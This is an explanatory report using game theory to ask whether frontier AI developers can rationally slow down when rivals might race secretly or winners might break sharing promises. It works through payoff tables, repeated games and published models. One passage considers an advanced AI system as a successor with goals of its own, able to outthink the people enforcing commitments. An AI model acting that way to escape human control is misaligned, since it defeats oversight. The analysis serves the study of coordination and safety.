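# Whether an AI developer can rationally slow down when rivals or successors may break the bargain

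## What is the bargain, and who could break it?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable AI systems and are known in the field as frontier developers. Several of their leaders believe that coming systems could slip out of human control or help people do great harm, and that safety research needs more time than the present pace allows. But a developer that slows down to allow that time may fall behind one that does not. Developers might avoid this with a bargain in which each slows on condition that the others do too, and whoever ends up in front shares the outcome with the rest. However, a rival may secretly keep racing, and the winner, or whoever takes over from it, may keep everything. Can slowing still be the better choice for a developer that knows this?

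On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. One copy lists 1,171 signatories, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on his blog a few days later. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down, in case they are needed. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they did not call for a pause. The signatories also disagreed with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he would rather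 have a plan than panic. In September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) found no new law eleven weeks later.

### Alice and Bob

The smallest version of the problem has two developers. Alice runs one and Bob runs the other. (They could equally be governments: *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause.)

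Alice and Bob each have two fears. The first is that haste, by either of them, will end in catastrophe. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, explains that safety work takes time: at every stage of development, people have to make sure that the systems they build next will not destroy them. The second fear is that the other will win. Amodei (2026) expressed both fears in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that building the technology too fast is "reckless" and that not building it may simply leave it to authoritarian powers.

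Either developer could in principle slow down tomorrow. Huamani and Chan (2026) make this point about the real companies in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. The obstacles they list are competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and a White House that does not want to lose its lead over China. Small leads between companies also make slowing down harder. When Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026, Amodei called the delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

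A bargain between Alice and Bob is conceivable because a catastrophe would ruin both of them, including the one who was ahead, whereas a win for Bob would hurt only Alice. In an ordinary arms race one side can hope to win, but in this one, as a 2023 article in Time put it, the winner may be advanced AI itself. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, concludes that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, include both the fear of losing and the fear of catastrophe in a formal model of two firms. Each firm earns more as its own capabilities grow and less as its rival's grow. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good, and it becomes more likely the further the leading firm gets ahead of safety research.

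### The choice in numbers

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A *payoff* is a number for how much a player values an outcome. In this example, Alice's payoff is 100 if she wins and controls the whole outcome, and 0 if there is a catastrophe or if Bob wins and shares nothing. She cannot know in advance which of these will happen, so she multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the results. The sum is her *expected utility*.

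The probabilities in this example are invented. If both developers slow, they are certain to avoid catastrophe and each has an even chance of winning, so each expects half of 100, which is 50. If Alice races while Bob slows, she always beats him, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe is only 60 per cent, so she expects 60 and Bob expects 0. If both race, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 30 per cent and each again has an even chance of winning, so each expects 15. The table lists Alice's number first.

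| | Bob slows | Bob races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice slows** | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| **Alice races** | 60, 0 | 15, 15 |

A player's *best response* is the option that gives them the most, given what the other player does. Alice's best response is to race whatever Bob does, because racing gives her 60 instead of 50 if he slows and 15 instead of 0 if he races. Bob faces the same payoffs. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing strategy alone. The only equilibrium in this table is for both developers to race, and each then expects 15, although each could expect 50 if both slowed.

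Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies, none of which could risk slowing down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described the same problem in his comment on the July statement, saying that going slower would provide time that everyone needs, but no single actor is willing to stop.

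Whether the name fits depends on the numbers, which nobody has measured. If the lone racer's chance of avoiding catastrophe were 40 per cent instead of 60, and the table's other assumptions stayed the same, Alice would get 40 by racing against a Bob who slows, which is worse than the 50 she gets by slowing with him. Both slowing would then be an equilibrium. Both racing would still be one too, since a lone slower still gets 0, so Alice's choice would depend on what she believes Bob will do. Scoring a victory by Bob as zero is also harsh, because most people would rather see a competitor win than see everyone dead. Any higher score would make slowing more attractive.

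### Two promises with different due dates

The bargain is an attempt to move from 15 to 50 and stay there. It contains two promises, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

Under the *slowdown promise*, Alice and Bob each agree to slow down, and each keeps or breaks that promise before anyone has won. Under the *sharing promise*, the winner gives the other part of what it controls, so the winner keeps or breaks that promise afterwards. The chief executives who spoke up in September were talking about the slowdown promise. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes the three steps in Amodei's plan: independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and coordination between states. All three concern the pace of development, not how a winner would treat the losers. People discuss the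 sharing promise mainly in online debates about decision theory.

The bargain's appeal can be explained by *risk aversion*, which means preferring a sure share to a gamble with the same average share. Suppose Alice can have either half of the outcome for certain or a coin toss for all of it. Her average share is one half either way. If she values half of the outcome at 80 and the whole at 100, because the first half already covers most of what she cares about, then the sure half is worth 80 to her and the coin toss is worth 50. The bargain would appeal less to a developer who was certain of winning. *The Tragedy of Productivity (2025)* grants that such a developer might rationally prefer the race to a deal that shares the gains, but argues that no one knows who will win while the race is on.

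The slowdown promise has to be kept every day from the start until somebody wins. Bob could break it with one large training run in a data centre he hasn't mentioned to anyone, and at least at first, the people in a position to break it are the people who made it. The sharing promise has to be kept only after the race, perhaps years later. By then the loser has nothing to share, so only the winning side can break the promise. Bob could slow down as he agreed, win honestly, and leave the company to people who give Alice nothing.

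Alice's remedies differ too. If she catches Bob racing in time, she can race again. Fudenberg and Koh show that when a firm's capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking the slowdown more tempting. Outsiders may have little evidence to go on. *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches' sceptical commentary on Anthropic's six-week delay, notes that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. It acknowledges that something probably moved, because Anthropic also disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. If Bob's side breaks the sharing promise, Alice may easily detect it but be unable to do anything about it, because the winner might hold a *decisive advantage*, a lead so large that the others can no longer resist or punish it.

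### Who decides when the promise falls due

In this report, a *successor* is whoever controls the decision at that later moment. Successors matter most for the sharing promise, but they can also matter for the slowdown promise if the slowdown is long. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that getting the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Few chief executives could vouch for their company's conduct for that long.

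The least obvious successor is the same leader at a later time. Alice made her promise when she needed Bob's restraint, and after winning she no longer needs anything from him. This is a *commitment problem*: a deal that all sides prefer fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself now. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) takes the general point from the theory of war. When one side is growing stronger, the other has little reason to believe that it will honour the present terms later, and may act before its own position weakens. The deal can fail even if Alice is sincere when she promises, because Bob may doubt that she will still want to keep her promise after she wins.

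New leaders or owners have a simpler excuse: they never gave their word and may see the promised share as a gift out of their own property. Ownership can change quickly. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). In its prospectus, as quoted by Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". That warning does not cover the possibility that the company might one day hand a large part of its winnings to a rival.

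A government that takes control of the winning company may hold that no agreement between private firms can limit what a state does for its own security. The first reactions to the September endorsements give Bob little reassurance about this. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing said the proposal came from a Cold War playbook. A state can also pressure a developer without taking it over. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was about terms of use, not sharing, but it suggests what might happen to a company that insisted on keeping an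 awkward promise.

The last possible successor is the AI system itself, which may have goals of its own to which Alice's word is irrelevant. Mohseni studies this case in a model of bargaining between humanity and AI. Any device that commits the AI to future terms has to hold even if the AI becomes able to outthink the people enforcing it. Mohseni therefore expects such a device to work best if people set it up while they still have leverage, either because the AI depends on what they supply or because they can penalize it heavily. Mohseni acknowledges that the argument assumes, without proof, that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI grows more capable. If AI instead remains a tool with no goals of its own, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls the tool, and Bob again has to consider whether Alice, her shareholders and her government will keep the bargain.

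## When would a developer slow down without any bargain?

In the first table, Alice won every time she raced against a slower Bob. That made racing look better than it probably is, since the slower developer sometimes has the better idea and the faster one sometimes has setbacks. The next example assumes that a lone racer wins 80 per cent of the time and the slower developer wins the other 20, though these figures are as arbitrary as the earlier ones. To simplify the arithmetic, winning is now worth 1 instead of 100, while defeat and catastrophe are still worth 0.

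The chance of avoiding catastrophe is σ (sigma) when exactly one developer races and *d* when both race. If both slow, they are certain to avoid catastrophe and each wins half the time. Alice's payoff again comes first.

| | Bob slows | Bob races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice slows** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2σ, 0.8σ |
| **Alice races** | 0.8σ, 0.2σ | 0.5*d*, 0.5*d* |

If Bob slows, Alice gets 0.5 by slowing and 0.8σ by racing, so racing is better for her only if σ is above 0.625. If Bob races, she gets 0.2σ by slowing and 0.5*d* by racing, so slowing is better only if *d* is below 0.4σ. This second condition is hard to meet because joining the race raises Alice's chance of winning from 20 to 50 per cent. Slowing is therefore better only if joining would eliminate more than 60 per cent of the remaining chance of avoiding catastrophe.

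### Four games from one table

Each of the two comparisons can go either way, which makes four possible games.

Suppose σ is 1 and *d* is 0.6. One developer hurrying alone does no harm, but when two hurry, they cause a catastrophe 40 per cent of the time.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Bob slows | Bob races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice slows** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| **Alice races** | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3 |

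Alice does better by racing whatever Bob does. She gets 0.8 instead of 0.5 if he slows down, and 0.3 instead of 0.2 if he races. The same is true for Bob, so they both race and get 0.3 each.

Now let *d* fall to 0, so that two racers are certain to cause a catastrophe.

| Chicken | Bob slows | Bob races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice slows** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| **Alice races** | 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0 |

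Alice still races if Bob slows, but she slows if Bob races, because a payoff of 0.2 is better than nothing. This is the game of Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. It has two equilibria in which one developer races and the other slows, and each developer would prefer to be the racer. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random, each racing 60 per cent of the time, so both race and destroy everything 36 per cent of the time.

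For the third game, let σ be 0.6 and *d* be 0.3.

| Stag Hunt | Bob slows | Bob races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice slows** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.12, 0.48 |
| **Alice races** | 0.48, 0.12 | 0.15, 0.15 |

Here Alice's best response is to copy Bob. Both slowing and both racing are equilibria, but each developer does much better if both slow. The stag hunt is named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. The first example had the same values of σ and *d* but was a prisoner's dilemma, and the game changed because the slower developer now has a one in five chance of winning.

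Finally, keep σ at 0.6 and lower *d* to 0.2.

| Slowing is always best | Bob slows | Bob races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice slows** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.12, 0.48 |
| **Alice races** | 0.48, 0.12 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Alice slows whatever Bob does, and so does Bob. Neither of them needs a promise from the other.

The margins in the last two tables are small. If Alice thought σ was 0.65 rather than 0.6, racing against a slow Bob would be worth 0.52 to her, and the Stag Hunt would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody can estimate the chance of avoiding an unprecedented catastrophe to within five percentage points, so two sensible developers could conclude from the same evidence that they are playing different games.

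The tables also leave out the value of speed, such as earlier profits or medicines. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who cut corners earn 2 each per round, while two careful players earn 1 each. Without a risk of disaster, they would have no reason to want a joint slowdown, which is known as Deadlock. Over the whole race, two careful players expect 59 each, and two who cut corners expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. A joint slowdown is therefore better only if the risk of disaster over the race is above about 13 per cent.

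In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee, estimates what society as a whole would lose from delay. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he assumes a further 0.1 per cent annual risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would remove both risks, he concludes, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that is quite easy to achieve for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades. A company that loses revenue during every month of delay may weigh the delay differently.

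### Which game do the published models describe?

The companies' behaviour can't show whether they are in a Stag Hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because developers who expect each other to race will race in both. Grace compares them to cities that are each hauling a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can. An observer can't tell from the hauling whether the horse contains treasure or soldiers.

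So the answer depends on assumptions about payoffs. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American policy research organisation RAND, model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less weight to safety. They assume that one of the two will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking on most tasks of economic or military importance. The country that develops it first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, the extra danger reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half.

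Accelerating alone thus gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses it *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger, and what they call a coordination game, with the same two equilibria as the Stag Hunt, if the loss is larger. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.2, it becomes a coordination game when *c* passes 24. The title of their report therefore overstates its result, which depends on how the danger compares with the prize.

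Abraham and colleagues dismiss Chicken as unrealistic for AGI. They can do so partly because their model gives *c* the same value whether one country accelerates or both do. That amounts to making *d* equal to σ in Alice and Bob's table, so a second racer adds no danger and the best response to a racing rival is always to race. They list this assumption among the model's limitations and accept that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. For a developer considering slowing alone, this assumption matters most, because it rules out the only two games in which slowing is the better response to a racing rival.

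In a second version of the RAND model, AGI may arrive in any round, and both countries earn money from ordinary AI until it does. With the numbers above, *c* at 14 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI arriving each round, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 10 when AGI arrives. If each country fixes its pace in advance, both will keep to the baseline only if doing so earns at least 1.1 more per round from ordinary AI than accelerating alone. I would not expect the slower developer to earn more, since the faster one usually has the better product to sell.

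 Abraham and colleagues do mention one way it could happen: small accidents might provoke a public backlash that stalls the country in a hurry.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium the two countries sabotage each other.

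*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, models a race in which nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence, and a side that builds it alone either wins or causes a catastrophe. In this model, building alone is a mistake once the expected harm from catastrophe exceeds the expected gain from winning. If catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, that happens at a risk of 50 per cent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent. Above the threshold, the game is a Stag Hunt rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. How bad it would be to lose does not affect the threshold, because fear of losing is a reason to race only if the rival is racing too.

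A commenter on the essay argued that the benefit of winning might be as large as the harm of a catastrophe. For an individual leader, getting superintelligence soon could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The essay's author answered that few government decision-makers think this way but that the heads of AI companies might. If they do, the people with the most direct control over the pace of development need the most persuading to slow down.

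In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue from their opponents' premises that the race to superintelligence is a Stag Hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. The case for an American crash programme assumes that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. If so, China would have good reason to attack American data centres before the programme was finished, because the finished system could disable China's nuclear deterrent. A system able to defeat a superpower's army could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, a handful of people would hold enough power to overthrow American democracy. States that cared about survival would therefore prefer that nobody raced, and would race only if they expected others to.

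Their numerical example shows how much depends on that expectation. The United States puts the risk of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10 per cent. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. So it builds. If it could get the second figure below 10 per cent, it would hold back. (The payoff table printed in the paper appears to have two cells the wrong way round, since with those numbers cooperating would always be best.)

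The argument works against people who accept both premises. It is weaker against companies, which no one expects to put national survival first, and weaker still against anyone who doubts the danger. Carlsmith also thinks the race can resemble a Stag Hunt, but warns that a player who does not believe in the risk will race whatever the others do and would not want a joint slowdown.

In his example, the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if your side builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Suppose the world after a joint slowdown is worth halfway between your victory and the rival's. If the rival slows down, slowing down too is then your best choice only if you value the rival's victory at more than about a ninth of your own. A developer who considers defeat as bad as extinction would still race, even though racing adds 40 percentage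 points to the risk of extinction.

### Slowing alone from in front

Real developers seldom start level, as Alice and Bob do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, an unreviewed preprint, includes a capability gap between the two sides. A safe win is worth 1. A safe defeat is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, or nothing if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe is a loss of *C*, which can be larger than 1. A win leads to catastrophe 15 per cent of the time if the winner raced, and never if it paused.

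The preprint first maps the case where the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part. Under the formulas in its appendix, if the two sides are equal, pausing is the best response to a pause once *C* is above about 1.6, but the best response to racing only once *C* is above about 8.9. Between those values the sides are in a Stag Hunt, which the preprint calls the world of Trust. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the lower threshold drops to about 0.8.

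If one side (the leader) has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both go at the same pace, it does better by pausing once *C* is above about 1, even if the other side (the laggard) races. The laggard races against a paused leader until *C* reaches about 3.7. Between these two values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, a situation the preprint calls Subversion. Pausing is still worthwhile for the leader because it still wins two times out of three.

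Carlsmith calls this kind of restraint burning a lead. The leader needs nobody's agreement to do it, but can do it only while its lead lasts, which by Amodei's account is rarely more than a few months. Even a rival with far fewer chips can catch a leader that stops. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress might slow during a pause, but AI systems that do AI research might also speed it up.

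A more serious worry is that a more reckless rival may win instead. *We're not ready* describes how poorly designed regulation could drive the developers most concerned about risk out of the field while the less concerned race ahead. A voluntary pause could have the same effect. In the preprint's model, the leader's pause cuts the total risk of catastrophe from 15 to 5 per cent, but only because the laggard is no more reckless than the leader would have been. If a win by the laggard carried a risk of about 58 per cent, the pause would leave the total risk unchanged, and above that it would increase it. A leader therefore needs to judge its rival's safety work as well as its own.

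American developers and officials fear that slowing alone would let China take the lead, according to Axios, as its openly released models are closing the gap. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. Yet *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that AI executives are asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

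### Slowing alone from behind

A developer that is behind seems to have less to give up by slowing down. If it is going to lose the race anyway, it may prefer to lose to a leader that isn't under pressure to hurry. It could also move its staff to safety research and publish the results, as Carlsmith suggests for a developer that drops out.

The preprint's formulas imply the opposite. If the leader keeps racing, a laggard with a 10 per cent chance of winning reduces that chance to about 2 per cent by pausing. The risk of catastrophe falls only from 15 to 14.6 per cent, because the leader will almost certainly win. The laggard would accept this only if it considered catastrophe about 17 times as bad as victory is good. In the race experiment mentioned earlier, falling behind also pushed players towards unsafe development.

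The case for pausing from behind depends on whether the leader responds. Once the laggard has stopped, racing raises the leader's chance of winning only from 90 to 98 per cent and brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. In the model, the leader always prefers to pause. The laggard also gains, because it keeps its 10 per cent chance of winning and the danger disappears. This reasoning fails if the laggard thinks the leader's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe, or if the leader is racing against a third developer.

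The leader also has to believe that the laggard has stopped. With the leader paused, the laggard could raise its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent by secretly starting again, and it would want to unless *C* is above 3.7. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* made this objection to any company or country that halts alone, writing that the announcement "is not credible without assurances". If the leader can't check, it has little reason to stop, which gives a laggard that foresees this little reason to stop first.

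## Can the threat of renewed racing keep both developers slow?

In the examples so far, Alice and Bob each choose once. Real developers choose again with every training run, so Alice can hold back as long as Bob does and return to racing if she catches him racing. Bob therefore has to weigh what he would gain before she notices against what he would lose afterwards.

### The prisoner's dilemma in rounds

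Suppose Alice and Bob play the same prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, each gets 0.5 if both slow and 0.3 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 0.8 and the other gets 0.2. These numbers are now more like yearly earnings, a large change from their earlier meaning as chances of winning the whole race.

Under the strategy game theorists call *grim trigger*, Alice slows until Bob races, then races in every later round. By racing, Bob gains 0.3 at once (0.8 instead of 0.5) but loses 0.2 in each later round (0.3 instead of 0.5). He gives the next round a weight of δ (delta) relative to the present one, the round after that δ², and so on, so his weighted losses add up to 0.2δ/(1 − δ). This equals his gain of 0.3 when δ is 0.6, so Bob slows if δ is at least 0.6 and races if it is lower.

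Impatience lowers the weight, and so does the chance that there will be no next round. If Bob's patience alone would give a weight of 0.9, and the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending before Alice can respond, the weight is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the threat still works. With a 40 per cent chance of ending, the weight falls to 0.54 and the threat fails. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* treats the weight, δ, purely as the probability that the game continues. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), so a weight of 0.6 means two and a half rounds. A round is the time Alice needs to notice that Bob is racing and speed up again. If that takes six months, even perfectly patient developers must expect the race to last at least 15 months for the threat to work.

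The threat of renewed racing fails if both developers know which round is the last. Neither can punish the other after that round, so both race in it. Their choices in the second-to-last round therefore can't affect what happens next, so they race in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. For this reason, Abraham and colleagues model a race to AGI that ends at random, with the main prize arriving only when it ends.

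In their model, the threat can keep both countries slow even when slowing down earns nothing extra from ordinary AI. The earlier example put the shared cost at 14 and the chance of AGI arriving in any round at 10 per cent. When the countries in that example fixed their pace in advance, slowing together was stable only if it earned more from ordinary AI than accelerating alone. With grim trigger, a country that accelerates has only one round in which to profit from its head start. The head start is worth 24 if AGI arrives in that round, or 2.4 on average. If AGI does not arrive, both countries accelerate until it does, so the country that cheated bears the cost of 14 either way. If ordinary AI earns the same at every pace, the threat works as long as the chance of AGI arriving in the next round is below about 58 per cent.

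Abraham and colleagues assume that chance is constant, but acknowledge that it might rise as knowledge accumulates. The threat would then weaken as AGI came closer. If both countries could foresee a date after which no threat would work, they would both race from that date, and the argument about the last round would apply again.

Grim trigger is also harsher than it needs to be. If Bob weights the next round at 0.9, two rounds of racing reduce his payoff by 0.342, which is more than his gain of 0.3, so Alice could go back to slowing after two rounds. She may also accuse him wrongly, and under grim trigger they would then race forever. Permanent punishment hurts Alice as much as Bob, so if he proposes a fresh start after she catches him, she would do better to accept. If he expects her to accept straight away, he has little to fear. A short punishment may therefore deter him better than an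 endless one, provided she is willing to carry it out.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

AI development doesn't come in rounds, so Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change their speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety, meaning the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

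There is no danger as long as the more capable firm is no further along than safety. Once it gets ahead of safety, a disaster can strike at any moment. The rate at which disasters strike, called the *hazard*, stays the same or rises as the firm gets further ahead. The danger comes from what the firm has already built, so if both firms pause while the leader is ahead of safety, they remain exposed until safety catches up.

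Each firm's flow of profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's, until a disaster ends both flows. If both firms race, each firm's profit therefore grows at α − β. The firms discount future profit at rate *r* and ignore harm to other people. Fudenberg and Koh note that slowing down would be easier to sustain if the firms took that harm into account.

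The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader chooses when to start waiting for it. Once level, the firms race if they are below the safety threshold, pace (move at speed *g*) if they are at it, pause if they are a little above it, and race if they are far above it.

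This arrangement may require the leader to let its rival catch up before the two can slow down together. A company that has spent billions of dollars to gain a lead of a few months will not want to give it up.

### Two cutoffs and three regions

Which of the two profiles is an equilibrium depends on the *effective hazard*. This is the constant hazard that would give an endless race, starting level with safety, the same value as it has under the actual, changing hazard.

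If two level firms on the safety threshold pace together, each gets 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) for every unit of its current profit flow. If they race together, each gets 1/(*r* − (α − β) + effective hazard). Pacing is at least as good as racing if the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race. Below this first cutoff, neither firm wants the slowdown.

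The second cutoff is (1 − *g*)α, the extra profit growth a firm gets from racing instead of pacing while its rival's behaviour stays the same. Above this cutoff, it is a mistake for a firm to always race, even if its rival does, because a short time on the threshold reduces the danger enough to outweigh the lost profit.

The second column of the table uses the example in the paper, where α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5.

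| Effective hazard | In the example | Always racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

The middle region resembles the Stag Hunt, since each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The region's width is (1 − *g*)β, so it widens as each firm's progress does more harm to its rival. Greater harm makes a joint slowdown more attractive without making it any more worthwhile to slow alone. In the top region, the theorem rules out only the profile in which both firms race in every situation, so it doesn't prove that every other equilibrium is safe.

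In the example, the discount rate is 3 and the effective hazard is 0.9, which falls in the middle region. The leader and the safety threshold both start at 0.20, and the follower starts at 0.10. If the leader paces while the follower races, the follower closes the gap after 0.2 units of time. The leader's profit stays constant during that time because its own progress exactly offsets the effect of the follower's. After discounting, this period is worth about 0.150 per unit of the leader's initial profit flow. If both then race, the remaining time is worth about 0.189, for a total of 0.3396. Racing from the beginning gives the leader 1/2.9, or 0.3448, so it should race at once against a rival that always races.

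Now suppose the follower will start pacing once it catches up. The leader's first move is the same, but the later period is worth 0.220 instead of 0.189. This raises the total to 0.370, which makes pacing first better than racing. By these figures, the leader loses about 1.5 per cent by pacing first if the follower never slows, and gains about 7 per cent if the follower slows after catching up.

Faster safety progress favours pacing. It makes a race less dangerous, but it also reduces how much progress a firm gives up by pacing, and Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong. If the hazard were a constant 0.9 above the threshold and *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the upper cutoff would fall from 1 to 0.8, and always racing would no longer be an equilibrium. If the hazard instead rises in proportion to the distance above safety, a racing equilibrium can persist no matter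 how close safety progress comes to full speed.

A slowdown that both firms would have accepted early can also become one that neither wants. Suppose again that the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold. Two level firms will pause and wait for safety only if they are less than about 0.06 above it, a distance they would cover in about an eighth of a unit of time by racing. Beyond that point they prefer to keep racing, because they discount the future so heavily that the safe period afterwards does not make up for the wait, during which their profits stand still and the danger continues.

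### What threats add when everyone can see

In the equilibria so far, the firms respond only to their present positions, not to past conduct. Fudenberg and Koh then consider a grim trigger strategy, in which both firms pace until one departs from the agreed path and then race forever. For a broad range of profit functions, they find that the firms can sustain permanent pacing exactly when each prefers it to a race at every point along the way. The result requires that the hazard never exceed the upper cutoff, so that racing is the best response to racing and the threat is credible.

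This is the repeated prisoner's dilemma with very short rounds. If Alice notices immediately when Bob speeds up, he gains almost nothing before she responds. The weight on the next round is then close to 1, and the threat works whenever both prefer slowing together to racing together. In the example, grim trigger doesn't widen the range of hazards in which permanent pacing is possible. Even without grim trigger, a follower races whenever it is behind, so a firm that breaks away soon faces a racing rival.

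When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, threats cannot sustain pacing, because either firm can guarantee itself at least the value of the race by racing. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough, racing forever is the only possible outcome from a level start. With α at 2 and β at 1, this requires a discount rate above 4.5, compared with 3 in the example. More patient firms might find some other arrangement.

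One such arrangement is to take turns. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma above, a single racer does no harm, so Alice and Bob could race in alternate rounds. Whoever has to slow gains only 0.1 by cheating, and the threat of permanent racing deters this even if the next round has a weight of as little as 0.2. Fudenberg and Koh also construct an equilibrium in which the firms develop in turn and both earn more than by pacing, provided the discount rate and the hazard together are below α. But Alice would be unwise to let Bob go first if the race could end during his turn.

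### How long can cheating stay hidden?

Companies develop models internally before they release them. In the last part of their paper, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival sees a new capability only after a fixed lag, when the firm that built it puts it to use. A firm that races secretly for the whole lag gains a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag. Its rival cannot close that lead by racing after it finds out.

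Below the lower cutoff, pacing is impossible at any lag. Above the upper cutoff, it is possible at every lag, because firms would pace even without a threat. Between the cutoffs, it is possible only up to a critical lag, provided the hazard always stays below the upper cutoff. At the critical lag, the profit from a secret lead exactly offsets the danger of the race that follows.

The next table applies their formula to the same numbers as before, except that the hazard is constant above the safety threshold because the formula requires a maximum hazard.

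| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing is possible |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The times in the table are in the model's own units, not years. A firm that raced for 0.61 units while its rival paced would multiply its profit by about 2.5 once it put the results to use, compared with about 1.4 if it had paced. When the hazard falls by a third, from 0.9 to 0.6, the permissible lag falls by about 85 per cent. So two companies that agree about everything except how dangerous their systems are could disagree about whether six-monthly disclosures are enough.

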